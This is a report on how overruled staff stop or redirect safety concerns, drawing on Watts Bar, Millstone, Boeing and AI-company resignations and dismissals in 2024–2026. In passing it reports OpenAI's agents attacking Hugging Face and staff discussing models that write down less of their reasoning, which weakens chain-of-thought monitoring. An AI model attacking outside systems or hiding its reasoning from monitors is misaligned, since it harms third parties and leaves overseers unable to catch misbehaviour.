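On 11 December, the NRC's senior resident inspector at the plant asked why operators had opened and closed two valves. Two managers answered in writing that one reason was to allow a repair, although the repair had started hours before the operators opened the valves. A week later, the shift manager told NRC investigators that nobody had raised concerns about the start-up. In emails, he wrote that he had been talked into it, that senior management had really made the decision, and that he had not told the NRC this.

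TVA's internal review team first drafted a report that blamed both the control room and the outage control centre. The final version no longer blamed the outage control centre and left out the operators' objections. The NRC listed this as an apparent violation in March 2020 but did not include it among the violations it cited that November.

An operator who had been in the control room and then read the final report would have learned that leaders can reject a warning and also blame the crew for going ahead. In the earlier rule for when an employee speaks up, this lowers *p*, her estimate of the chance that leaders will listen, and raises *c*, the personal harm from speaking.

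### How the NRC detects a chilled workplace

The NRC uses the term *chilled work environment* for a workplace where employees believe their employer suppresses or discourages safety concerns. The agency recognises that a single decision can create one. It does not have to prove that a manager punished anyone, because the belief itself can keep people quiet.

The NRC began its review in late 2015 after receiving concerns about the plant, and used workers' allegations, inspections and interviews with staff. TVA's inspector general investigated a hotline complaint it received in January 2016 and passed information to the NRC. Investigators also looked at how the plant's own reporting channels worked, including the corrective action programme, where staff log faults of any kind, and the employee concerns programme, for people who would rather not go through their manager.

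On 23 March 2016, the NRC told TVA in *Chilled Work Environment for Raising and Addressing Safety Concerns* (2016) that operators did not feel free to raise safety concerns because they feared retaliation and did not feel that anyone was addressing their concerns. The NRC had not found any serious safety violations at that point.

The most detailed figures come from TVA's employee concerns programme. In February 2016, the programme hired two outside consultants, who interviewed 45 randomly chosen operations staff.

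| What shift staff told the consultants | Share of the 45 |
|---|---|
| They would raise a safety or quality concern with their supervisor or managers | 100% |
| They felt comfortable questioning the outage control centre or site management | 79% |
| They doubted that they could report a safety or quality problem without fearing retaliation | 33% |
| They doubted that they could raise concerns of any kind without such fear | 49% |
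| They had experienced a negative reaction to a concern they raised | 38% |
| They knew someone who had | 66% |

Everyone the consultants asked at Watts Bar said they would report a safety concern, but asking only that would have missed how readily some would back down. Staff who felt comfortable questioning a decision said they would still do as they were told if the outage control centre pushed back. Several said that operators used to push back at "level 10" but would now do so only at "level 1". This is the closest Watts Bar evidence to a before-and-after comparison of how hard people pushed, though it relies on memory. The sample was only 45 people, so the true share who feared retaliation over a safety concern could have been anywhere from about 21% to 48%.

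Workers at the Watts Bar nuclear plant rated their trust in their unit supervisor at 4.9 out of 5, in the plant manager at 2.6 and in the site vice-president at 1.91. Zohar and Luria found that direct supervisors matter most for everyday safe behaviour, but a trusted shift manager at Watts Bar could not protect his crew from a decision made higher up.

The site's leaders rejected the consultants' findings, according to the TVA Office of the Inspector General. One consultant was not invited to the second debriefing, which he attributed to the leaders' reaction to the first.

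### What the inspectors found six months later

In September 2016, NRC inspectors returned to see whether the plant had improved. The NRC's *Watts Bar Nuclear Plant* (2016) explains how they did it. They held 17 focus groups and 22 interviews with 136 people in total. For the focus groups, they randomly selected 10–20% of employees in eight departments and put people with colleagues at the same level, so nobody had to talk in front of a boss. They asked about four things:

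- whether employees were willing to raise concerns and managers encouraged them
- whether the corrective action programme worked
- whether the employee concerns programme worked
- whether managers detected and prevented retaliation and chilling effects

Nearly all employees said they would raise a nuclear safety concern, but nearly half thought retaliation was possible. Most did not believe that the plant reviewed concerns promptly or resolved them properly. They described the corrective action programme as a way to identify problems but not to solve them.

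Many employees were unwilling to raise concerns that they did not see as nuclear safety issues. When the inspectors asked for examples, employees mentioned faulty procedures, long-standing equipment problems, and work orders closed before the work was finished, all of which could affect nuclear safety. People could therefore sincerely say they would always report a nuclear safety concern while keeping quiet about its early signs. An AI company that asks testers whether they would report a "catastrophic risk" could get the same false reassurance.

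Most licensed operators reported slight improvements since March, but the inspectors found that the weaknesses extended well beyond the operations department. Employees thought the next planned outage, in spring 2017, would show whether anything had really changed, because schedule pressure is worst during outages. In Zohar's account, staff learn which priority is real when schedule and safety conflict.

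### Almost four years of recovery

In its letter of March 2016, the NRC gave TVA 30 days to submit a plan and asked it to tell the workforce about the letter promptly. TVA had to explain:

- what it would do immediately to keep performance acceptable
- how people independent of the affected department would assess the problem
- whether the measures that the NRC had ordered in 2009 had worked
- how it would look for the same problem in other departments
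- what it would change, and how it would measure the results
- how it would deal with the past performance of its two reporting programmes

The 2009 order followed investigations at another TVA plant, where a mechanic had been demoted for raising a safety concern. Before disciplining or dismissing anyone, TVA was supposed to check whether doing so might discourage other staff from speaking up. According to the NRC (2017), TVA failed to apply that process properly at Watts Bar from November 2014 to August 2016.

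A case from January 2016 shows why such a check is useful. TVA relieved a senior operator of his shift duties soon after he raised a safety concern. Managers said the reason was a performance issue more than three weeks earlier, and TVA found no retaliation. One of the consultants hired by the employee concerns programme thought it was clearly retaliation, and so did control-room staff. Even if the managers were telling the truth, the timing was likely to discourage others from raising concerns.

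TVA responded to the NRC with 51 actions, 25 of which were already complete. At first, it said the chill was confined to operations, and its analysis of the causes used the milder term "degraded work environment" 28 times. It later acknowledged management's role in creating a chilled workplace. It also questioned the method used by its inspector general's consultants and told him that much of their criticism was out of date. The consultants reviewed more than 400 interviews, but these were not a representative survey, so they show what happened to some people but not how common it was.

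The recovery was slow. In July 2017, the NRC issued another order, in which TVA agreed to a long list of corrective actions. In October 2018, the agency was still holding public meetings on progress, according to the Southeast Compact Commission's *Public Meeting Held re Safety Concerns at Watts Bar Nuclear Power Plant*. In December 2019, three years and nine months after the original letter, inspectors wrote that the plant "continued to make progress".

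It is hard to say how much of this the start-up caused. A 2013 survey had already put Watts Bar in the bottom tenth of the industry for safety culture, and its scores had been falling since 2009. Employees therefore had reasons to distrust their managers before the November override. They also told inspectors that some departments had gone through six to sixteen managers in six years, which would make it hard for any one manager to rebuild trust.

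### Penalties five years after the event

In November 2020, the NRC cited five violations and proposed a penalty of $903,471. It attributed the weak decision-making directly to the site vice-president and plant manager at the time. TVA argued that the rule telling operators to stop when unsure was only an aspiration. Its chief executive, Jeff Lyash, told the Associated Press that these were "problems of the past".

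The NRC rated the shift manager's inaccurate interview as more serious than all the other violations, including the decision to proceed with the start-up. He had objected to the start-up, given in, and then concealed his objection. The NRC's *Revised Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty $303,471* (2021) cut the proposed penalty by two-thirds, to the amount originally proposed for the interview violation.

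A separate case shows that retaliation is much harder to prove than a chill. In October 2020, the NRC fined TVA $606,942 over its treatment of two former employees in 2018 and 2019 (NRC, 2020). A licensing board ruled largely in TVA's favour a year later, and the NRC withdrew the whole case in its *Rescission of Escalated Enforcement Action*. The agency had sent its letter about the chill at Watts Bar only four months after the start-up. If it had needed to prove retaliation before acting, the plant's operators would have waited years.

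### Millstone and the order for independent oversight

Millstone, a three-reactor plant in Connecticut, had gone through a similar recovery two decades earlier. Dave Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer who followed safety-culture problems there from 1996 to 2000, mentions it in *Watts Bar Lacks a Proper Safety Culture* (2017).

In 1993, the NRC fined Millstone's owner, Northeast Utilities, $100,000 for harassing an engineer, Paul Blanch, who had raised safety concerns. In March 1996, *Time* magazine reported that another engineer, George Galatis, had spent years objecting to how the plant handled spent fuel. All three reactors were out of service by the end of that month. An NRC review group then concluded that for several years the plant had not tolerated dissent.

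In October 1996, the NRC ordered the company to write a plan for handling employees' concerns and to pay for an independent organisation to oversee it. Little Harbor Consultants took on the job, interviewing workers in repeated rounds, examining how managers dealt with concerns, and reporting in public. To prove it was ready to restart, the company had to show that employees were willing to raise concerns, that managers resolved them, and that the employee concerns programme worked. It also had to show that managers could recognise and deal with departments where people were still afraid.

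In June 1998, about 20 months after the order, the NRC's commissioners voted to allow the first restart. The agency lifted the order in March 1999. A second reactor restarted that spring, and the third never reopened.

Little Harbor repeated its interviews, so it could follow changes over time. But the workers knew that their plant would stay closed unless the answers improved, which gave them a reason to sound more confident than they felt. Little Harbor also observed how managers handled individual cases, which was a useful check on the workers' answers. The power company had an unusually strong incentive to change, since it could not sell electricity from a closed reactor.

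### Pressure on Boeing's certification staff

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some Boeing employees to check on its behalf that aircraft meet safety rules. These employees may have to tell their own employer that an aircraft isn't ready. Testers at an AI company are in much the same position, except that nobody outside the company has given them any authority.

In 2016, while Boeing was seeking certification for the 737 MAX, it surveyed its certification staff. Of those who responded, 39% reported undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it, according to results that a US House committee published in 2020. Boeing therefore had evidence of fear among these employees two years before the first of two 737 MAX crashes, which together killed 346 people. The survey doesn't show that silence caused the crashes, or that leaders had overridden the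 employees who felt pressure.

Congress then required an independent review. The FAA's expert panel examined more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents, conducted over 250 interviews and reported in February 2024. It found that senior managers and other employees saw the company's safety culture differently. Boeing had reorganised its certification staff so that other managers had fewer opportunities to interfere with them. But the panel thought managers could still retaliate, particularly through pay and the rankings used to decide whom to furlough. Employees also doubted the reporting systems would protect them.

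A panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight on 5 January 2024, shortly before the experts reported. Boeing urged its workers to use Speak Up, its internal reporting system. That spring, the company announced that reports had risen by more than 500% compared with 2023.

The pressure apparently continued. In September 2025, the FAA proposed about $3.1 million in fines for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a certification staff member to approve a 737 MAX in time for delivery, even though the staff member had found that the aircraft did not meet the standards.

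### When a rise in reports is a good sign

A company can receive more reports because its staff hide less, as with the nursing teams that reported more errors when they felt safer. If a factory's workers notice 500 problems one year and report 20% of them, then notice 300 the next year and report 60%, reports rise from 100 to 180.

Reports at Boeing rose too much and too suddenly for new factory faults to be the only cause, so people had almost certainly become more willing to report. Some were probably reporting old problems they had kept to themselves, and others may have been prompted by the publicity. A later fall would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that Boeing had dealt with the backlog or that workers had stopped reporting after seeing nothing happen. Boeing would have to publish how many reports led to a change for outsiders to tell which.

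Where people report also matters. Workers at Watts Bar took 34 allegations to the NRC in 2016, more than workers at any other American plant. The monthly rate rose from about 2 in the first eight months to 4 in the last four, after TVA had begun its reforms. The TVA Office of the Inspector General treated this as a bad sign, since employees who trust their managers have less reason to go to a regulator. An internal check had found that 12 of 15 first-line supervisors did not see the employee concerns programme as a place to take concerns, and 11 of those preferred the inspector general.

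But the NRC had just shown that it would act on workers' complaints, which may have encouraged others to come forward. TVA's Sequoyah plant had the second-highest number of allegations that year, 18, although a separate review by the TVA Office of the Inspector General found that operators there generally felt free to raise concerns. Internal and external reports are therefore more useful when read together.

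| | Reports to the regulator fall | Reports to the regulator rise |
|---|---|---|
| **Internal reports rise** | Staff probably trust the company's channels more | Publicity or a new problem may be prompting reports everywhere |
| **Internal reports fall** | There may be fewer problems, or people may have given up | Staff are probably going around their managers |

These are starting points for an investigation. A company would still have to interview people to find out which explanation was right.

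### What the different studies can show

None of these studies measured the same people's willingness to speak before and after a known override.

| Evidence | Who took part | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watts Bar, February 2016 | 45 randomly chosen shift staff | Asked about fear and experience as well as willingness | TVA's own programme commissioned the work and edited the report |
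| Watts Bar, September 2016 | 136 employees and managers | Covered many departments, with an outside regulator asking | No comparable earlier inspection |
| Millstone, 1996–99 | Workers in repeated rounds of interviews | Followed changes over time | Reopening depended on good results |
| Boeing, 2016 | Certification staff who chose to respond | Asked directly about pressure and fear | One survey, not linked to particular decisions |
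| Boeing, 2023–24 | More than 250 interviews | Independent panel with access to documents | No measurement from before the pressure began |

Watts Bar provides the best evidence linking overrides to less speaking up, because investigators documented a specific objection, the pressure that overcame it, and operators' accounts of pushing back less. But the pressure had been building for months, so the override alone may not explain the change. The evidence on recovery is more consistent, since it took years at both nuclear plants despite repeated follow-up by the regulator. These were among the worst cases in the industry, though, and a company that admitted a single bad override within a week might recover much faster.

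### Resident inspectors, licences and protected reporting

AI companies lack most of the arrangements that brought these cases to light. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products or corporate accounts. They propose letting independent auditors see companies' governance records and interview their staff.

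The NRC's resident inspector at Watts Bar knew the plant well enough to ask about two valves. No AI company has a government inspector based on site who could ask why a safety test ended early.

Licences also give the regulator leverage over companies and individuals. Northeast Utilities could not restart Millstone without permission, while an AI company generally needs no licence to train or release a model. Senior reactor operators hold personal licences that make them responsible for directing the work, which gives them formal grounds to refuse an order, whereas a head of testing at an AI company has only her job description. But a personal licence can also give people a reason to hide mistakes. In his email after the start-up, the shift manager joked about narrowly avoiding a trip to Atlanta, where the NRC has a regional office.

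Nuclear workers can take a concern straight to the regulator, and federal rules prohibit their employers from punishing them for it. Protections for AI staff are newer and narrower. The withdrawn case against TVA shows that even long-established rules don't guarantee that a worker will win, but they do give workers another way to raise a concern when their managers won't listen. At Watts Bar, complaints made outside the management chain helped start the investigation.

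## What staff of AI companies did when they were overruled

Since 2020, AI staff have written open letters, talked to reporters and explained their resignations in public. If the research on fear and futility applies to AI companies, staff whose leaders keep overruling them should eventually stop raising concerns. But a tester who has given up on her chief executive may still think that a journalist or an outside evaluator would listen. Taking a concern to a different listener instead of dropping it is *displaced voice*.

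The earlier rule, *p* × *B* > *c*, can cover this if outside channels get their own values. After four overrides, the head of testing stops going to her leaders because the expected benefit of 3.75 is now less than the downside of 4. But the overrides don't lower her opinion of outsiders. If she thinks there is a 60% chance that publicity would change a decision, going outside has an expected benefit of 6. She will do it if the danger to her career is 5, but not if it is 8. Two testers who have seen the same overrides could therefore act differently, with only one going public.

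### What technology workers do with an ethical concern

Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were working on, and what they did next. In the summer of 2022, the researchers collected 115 survey responses and interviewed 21 of the respondents. The engineers had a median of 15 years' coding experience and worked in many industries.

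Many had first tried to solve the problem inside the company. One found that an insurance system rounded off map coordinates and would wrongly refuse flood cover to some households. He suggested adding a "maybe" for houses near a boundary, but the client told him she didn't care. His manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned. Another engineer refused to go along with a rushed update to hospital software and told his manager to write him up or fire him. The managers then reconsidered. A third was uneasy about software that identifies faces. He persuaded his managers to settle for checking whether two pictures show the same person, partly by arguing that the team was too small for the harder task.

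Some engineers protested secretly instead of arguing or leaving. One who was supposed to build a tool for getting past spam filters deliberately built a bad one, and another only pretended to complete a task. Leaders don't learn about the objections this way, because the manager sees only poor work.

Engineers found it easier to resolve a concern about a bug than one about a whole product or business. A man who worked for a payday lender said that objecting to the business itself was "not really a concern you can raise", because it meant asking the founders to shut down. A chief executive can grant the head of testing's request for three more weeks. An AI researcher who thinks nobody should yet build more powerful models is in the same position as the payday lender's employee, and might go public without ever making a recommendation that leaders could reject.

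Money and immigration status also limited what people felt able to do. Engineers mentioned dependants, medical conditions and work visas that would force them to leave the country if they could not quickly find another job. One found it easier to act after receiving a life insurance payment. The researchers recruited people who already had a concern, so their study cannot show how common any of these responses is. A 2024 survey of 421 developers by researchers in Oslo suggests that speaking up may be uncommon. According to IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), over half of them regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, and most would ignore the problem if they were in a compromising position.

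### The personal risk for ethics staff

Raising concerns can be hard even for people whose job it is. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. The ethics staff's colleagues were mostly friendly, but product managers controlled the time and money, and leaders set launch dates. Teams often consulted the ethics staff only after training a model.

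The interviewees adapted in ways that an outsider could mistake for silence. One rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product. Some stopped engaging with teams that showed no interest and spent their time on those that did, so the teams least willing to listen may receive the fewest warnings. This fits the idea that people stop speaking up when they think it is futile, though it is also a sensible way to use limited time.

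An interviewee whom the researchers call Dave had started the AI ethics work at a previous employer. He left because he expected to find a problem close to a launch and have to become a whistleblower without protection. He also thought that people in his position were often too junior to tell a team to cancel a launch. Because he resigned before the conflict he expected, a count of overrides would not include his case. Another interviewee said that being loud about wanting more brakes was "a risky thing to do".

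Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many refused because of confidentiality agreements, legal advice or worries about privacy, and four participants did not want to be recorded. The study probably misses the most frightened people, but also those who were too content or too busy to reply.

### Google in 2020 and OpenAI in 2024

Many of the ethics staff brought up Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led Google's ethical AI team until December 2020. Google had asked her to withdraw a research paper on the risks of large language models or remove her name from it. She set conditions for staying, and Google said it had accepted her resignation. She says Google fired her. The dispute was about a publication, so it was not strictly an override. But two years later, people still cited her departure as evidence that speaking up was dangerous, especially for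 those from marginalised backgrounds, and the story could discourage them whether she had resigned or been fired.

Jan Leike objected inside OpenAI before he resigned in May 2024, and he criticised the company publicly as he left. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, he wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about core priorities "for quite some time" before reaching a breaking point, and that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had repeatedly refused his team's requests for computing power, which makes his case one of the closest matches to what the theory of futility predicts.

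Transformer counted eight people known for their concerns about AI safety who had recently left OpenAI. Two of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, were reportedly fired over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner says he was really fired for taking security concerns to the board. Daniel Kokotajlo said he gave up his equity so that he could criticise the company later.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter calling for a "right to warn". They asked companies to stop enforcing promises not to criticise them, to set up anonymous ways of reporting concerns, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. TheWrap's *AI Employees Should Have a ‘Right To Warn’ About Looming Trouble* attributed the recent departures to unease that OpenAI might overlook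 future dangers, not to a secret, unsafe breakthrough.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter and two resignations

The next big letter, in July 2026, had about a hundred times as many signatories. After OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, staff of the leading AI companies called for a slowdown in the most advanced development so that safety work could catch up. Jasmine Wang of OpenAI, a signatory quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, put the total at 1,386 and guessed that this was about 8–10% of all staff at these companies. Nearly 400 of the signatories worked at OpenAI, according to a later letter cited in The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*.

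Signing along with more than a thousand others is safer than objecting alone. This letter also asked the US government to set the pace, so signatories did not have to accuse their chief executives of anything. If Wang's guess is right, about nine in ten employees did not sign. Some will have disagreed with it, some may never have seen it, and some may have been afraid, but nobody knows how many were in each group.

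Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, after four months there and two months before any of his shares would have vested. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and most computing-intensive stage of building a model. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". But he said in an interview, reported in Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He was worried about what the company would do as the pressure grew.

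In Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, Coxon also describes executives and senior researchers who choose sensible-sounding words for the press but "express fear privately". He did not name them. If he is right, some of the people who make the final decisions are playing down their own concerns too, which would make it harder for their staff to judge what they really think.

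Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026). One was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger kept his job. That may have reassured his colleagues, though a junior tester could reasonably doubt that she would be treated the same way as someone so senior.

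David Robinson left OpenAI at the start of October. He had led the writing of the safety reports the company publishes with each major launch. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that his colleagues were smart and tried to make good choices, but that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* that Robinson wanted AI companies to adopt the layers of backup and slow planning used in nuclear power.

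Robinson thought he should have stayed and fought to change OpenAI's thinking, but that the speed of events made this next to impossible, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. Unusually for someone who left feeling that change was futile, he blamed the pace and a habit of fixing problems as they arose more than any one rejected recommendation. A company could make staff feel this way without overruling anyone, just by leaving no time for argument. OpenAI replied that it does pause training or hold models back when it needs to slow down, Mint reports.

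### Three dismissals at OpenAI

By 1 October 2026, OpenAI had dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Wang. They say the company punished them for their safety work, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal story, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

In a 2025 paper, all three had joined others in urging companies to preserve people's ability to read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, because this helps people catch a model that is misbehaving. In the summer of 2026, staff at some AI companies discussed models that would write down less of their reasoning. Balesni drafted a proposal for companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. He says that colleagues saw the draft, and that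 he also raised it with one of OpenAI's directors and a top executive.

Korbak was concerned about the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risks of AI models. Korbak says he warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry and made him the main technical contact.

Both men also communicated with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, another safety non-profit. Balesni says OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets from the proposal before sharing it. METR had hired Greenblatt to help with the inquiry, and Korbak wrote to him through OpenAI's chat system and on Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically.

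On 1 September the news site The Information published claims about a secret technique in OpenAI's Astra model, and OpenAI began a leak investigation. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the Signal chats. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information, and all three researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company. About a week after security staff examined their phones, OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings.

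The three fired OpenAI employees give different reasons for their dismissals. In a post quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, Balesni wrote that he was told he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that Korbak was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although he said "talking to METR was my job". Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says that she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself.

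In its 9 October statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI referred to a breach of trust beyond anything the researchers had described, but did not say what it was. The company denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right. The researchers can point to their record of internal objections, the differing explanations and the lack of anything in writing. In OpenAI's favor, a published story about a secret design is a reason to investigate, and disappearing messages make it hard for a company to check what its staff have shared. Employers also often keep the details of a dismissal private. OpenAI had tolerated a good deal of open dissent, too. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did, and "very happy" that he was allowed to say so.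 This makes it less likely that OpenAI fired him for his opinions alone, but doesn't rule out that it objected to his contact with outsiders.

### How the dismissals could discourage others

As at Watts Bar, the dismissals could keep other staff quiet even if nobody proves retaliation. In a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the three said the company's communications had made their former colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Korbak told the Journal that colleagues had said they were afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders.

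This evidence is second-hand and comes from people in a dispute with the company. Mowshowitz noticed that former OpenAI employees commented publicly on the dismissals while current ones did not. Current employees may have stayed silent out of fear, but they may also have been following advice from the company's lawyers, or have believed that OpenAI had good reasons it could not publish.

A colleague may stop speaking up even without believing the three. Suppose the head of testing worked at a company that had just dismissed colleagues in this way, and that losing her job would be a loss of 100 in the units used earlier. Before any override, speaking had an expected benefit of 7.5 and a downside of 4. She thinks it 90% likely that the company is telling the truth. If it isn't, she expects a 35% chance that her next objection will get her fired. That adds 10% × 35% × 100, or 3.5, to the downside,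 which now equals the benefit, so she no longer has a reason to speak.

Vague rules add to the problem. If staff knew exactly what the three had done wrong, they could avoid doing it and keep raising concerns. In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups.

Meanwhile, OpenAI's research leadership told staff that it "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included keeping models' reasoning readable and bringing in outside safety auditors. The company later disclosed a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood assessed its safety systems from inside, although METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. A colleague who saw this might conclude that OpenAI will take the advice but that giving it is dangerous, which would raise both *p* and *c*.

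### What anonymous staff said in November

AI staff kept talking to reporters after the dismissals. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios story from 24 November, drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources said that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful unreleased models, and that some wanted to stop training new ones altogether. Employees with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with the risks.

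According to these sources, people inside the companies argued about releases and training, which is evidence that staff were not generally silent. OpenAI also described its internal debates as frequent and often highly critical in its October statement. But researchers can have lively debates while fewer people formally recommend a delay to the executive who decides.

The employees distrusted what executives might do next. Only two months earlier, OpenAI had shelved the release of a model that failed its safety tests, and Anthropic told Axios that it had delayed some training to improve security. In the earlier example, one decision in the tester's favour after four overrides raised her estimate only from 0.375 to 0.44. The November sources may have been slow to change their minds for the same reason, or they may have thought these precautions fell far short of what the models required.

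### Inside, outside, in public, or out

| Who | Overruled on what | Objected inside | Contacted outsiders | Protested publicly | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru, Google, 2020 | A research paper | Yes | None known | Yes | Resigned or dismissed (disputed) |
| Leike, OpenAI, 2024 | Computing power and priorities | Yes | None known | On leaving | Resigned |
| "Right to warn" signatories, 2024 | No single decision | Varied | Varied | Yes, some anonymously | Most already had |
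| "Pacing the Frontier" signatories, 2026 | No single decision | Varied | Appealed to government | Yes | Wang later dismissed; most others unknown |
| Coxon, Anthropic, 2026 | Nothing known | Not known | Press | Yes | Resigned |
| Hubinger, Anthropic, 2026 | Nothing known | Not known | None known | Yes | Stayed |
| Korbak, Balesni and Wang, OpenAI, 2026 | METR's access, by Korbak's account | Yes | Yes, with permission by their account | Before and after dismissal | Dismissed |
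| Robinson, OpenAI, 2026 | No single decision | Not known | Press | On leaving | Resigned |
| Axios's sources, 2026 | Not described | Debates inside the companies | Press, anonymously | No | Varied or unknown |

Few of these people were responding to a known override. Leike comes closest, along with the two OpenAI employees whose emails about monitoring were ignored and later reached the New York Times, a clear example of displaced voice. Most of the others were protesting the general direction of a company or the whole industry, so the record is better evidence of how AI staff act when they are worried than when they are overruled.

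The order of events also varies. Leike and the email writers tried internal channels first, as the theory of displacement would predict. Korbak and Balesni used internal and external channels at the same time and regarded both as part of their jobs, so their talking to outsiders did not show that they had given up on their leaders.

### Other reasons for going public

Some staff may have spoken out because they had changed their minds about the danger. Coxon called METR's report on the Hugging Face attack "a bit of a 'holy s—' moment" and resigned days after reading it. The July letter also came after the attack. If new evidence of risk was the cause, staff should also have spoken out at companies with no known override, and at Anthropic they did. This explanation works less well for Leike, who described a long-running disagreement.

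Many staff who went public instead of telling their manager thought that no company could slow down alone while its rivals kept going. For someone who believes this, the government is the right audience even if her chief executive fully agrees with her, so greater worry alone doesn't explain the choice to go public. Within days of Coxon's resignation, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman both endorsed slowing development, though the Hugging Face attack and the July letter had also put pressure on them.

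Scarce skills are another possible explanation, because they make speaking up less risky. A sought-after researcher who loses one job can find another, while the engineers who depended on work visas could not count on that. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on how to do good with one's career, argues that staff objections work partly because AI companies fear losing people they need. The clearest show of this power, however, was in support of a leader. In November 2023, about 95% of OpenAI's staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate Altman, although Leike, Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner appear not to have signed.

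The dismissals show that scarce skills don't always protect people's jobs, and Coxon gave up shares he would soon have owned. Still, if the best-known researchers can risk speaking out and others can't, overrides could silence junior staff and contractors while the public keeps hearing from the well-known researchers. Reports of open dissent would then be accurate but give a false impression of how everyone else responded.

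### How many people said nothing

The two dozen people who spoke to Axios may be typical of staff at the leading AI companies, or they may be the most worried, and readers can't tell which from the number of sources alone. If Wang's guess about the July letter is right, those companies employ roughly 14,000 to 17,000 people, so two dozen sources would be fewer than one in 500 of them, even if every source were an employee.

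The public record can show that some AI staff take their concerns outside the company after being overruled, but not that most do. Suppose an override troubles 100 employees. Afterwards, 25 keep objecting inside the company, 10 sign an open letter, two talk to a reporter, one resigns with a public statement and 62 say nothing. A newspaper reader would see only the 13 who protested publicly and think that staff were refusing to be silenced, even though most had said nothing.

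A company's own count of the safety concerns staff raised before and after an override would help show whether they had begun to hold back, especially alongside a confidential survey. No published survey of AI company staff, either with a known response rate or from a random sample, appears to ask whether they hold back safety concerns. Even a random sample as small as the one at the Watts Bar nuclear plant would be informative.

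## What leaders and rules can do to keep concerns coming

An executive who suspects that staff have stopped raising concerns can ask them what worries them. In the early 2000s, senior managers at many hospitals began touring the wards to ask nurses what might harm the next patient. Researchers tested such visits in two randomised trials. Neither trial dealt with overrides, but they are among the best evidence on what happens when leaders invite concerns.

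### Executives on the wards

*The effect of executive walk rounds on nurse safety climate attitudes* (Thomas, Sexton and colleagues, 2005) reports the first trial, at a 711-bed teaching hospital in Houston. The researchers divided the hospital into 23 units and randomly chose 11 to receive visits, while the other 12 carried on as usual. Over about three months, an executive visited each of the 11 three times, spending 30 to 60 minutes asking about near misses, recent harm and what leaders could do to make the work safer. The executive also promised not to hold anyone responsible for revealing an error or voicing a concern.

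In a safety climate survey afterwards, nurses in the visited units averaged 78.3 out of 100 and nurses in the other units averaged 77.9, so the visits made no detectable difference to the units as a whole. The executives had asked everyone who attended a session to tell two absent colleagues about it, but any benefit apparently didn't spread.

The 85 nurses who remembered attending a session did score higher, averaging 81.0 against 74.9 for the nurses in the control units who hadn't attended one. They were also more likely to think that management would act on their safety suggestions (77% against 61%), which is close to the opposite of futility. More of them also thought that management avoided knowingly compromising safety for productivity (73% against 63%), but that gap was smaller and could be chance. Talking to an executive may make a nurse more hopeful without telling her much about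 what he does when safety conflicts with productivity.

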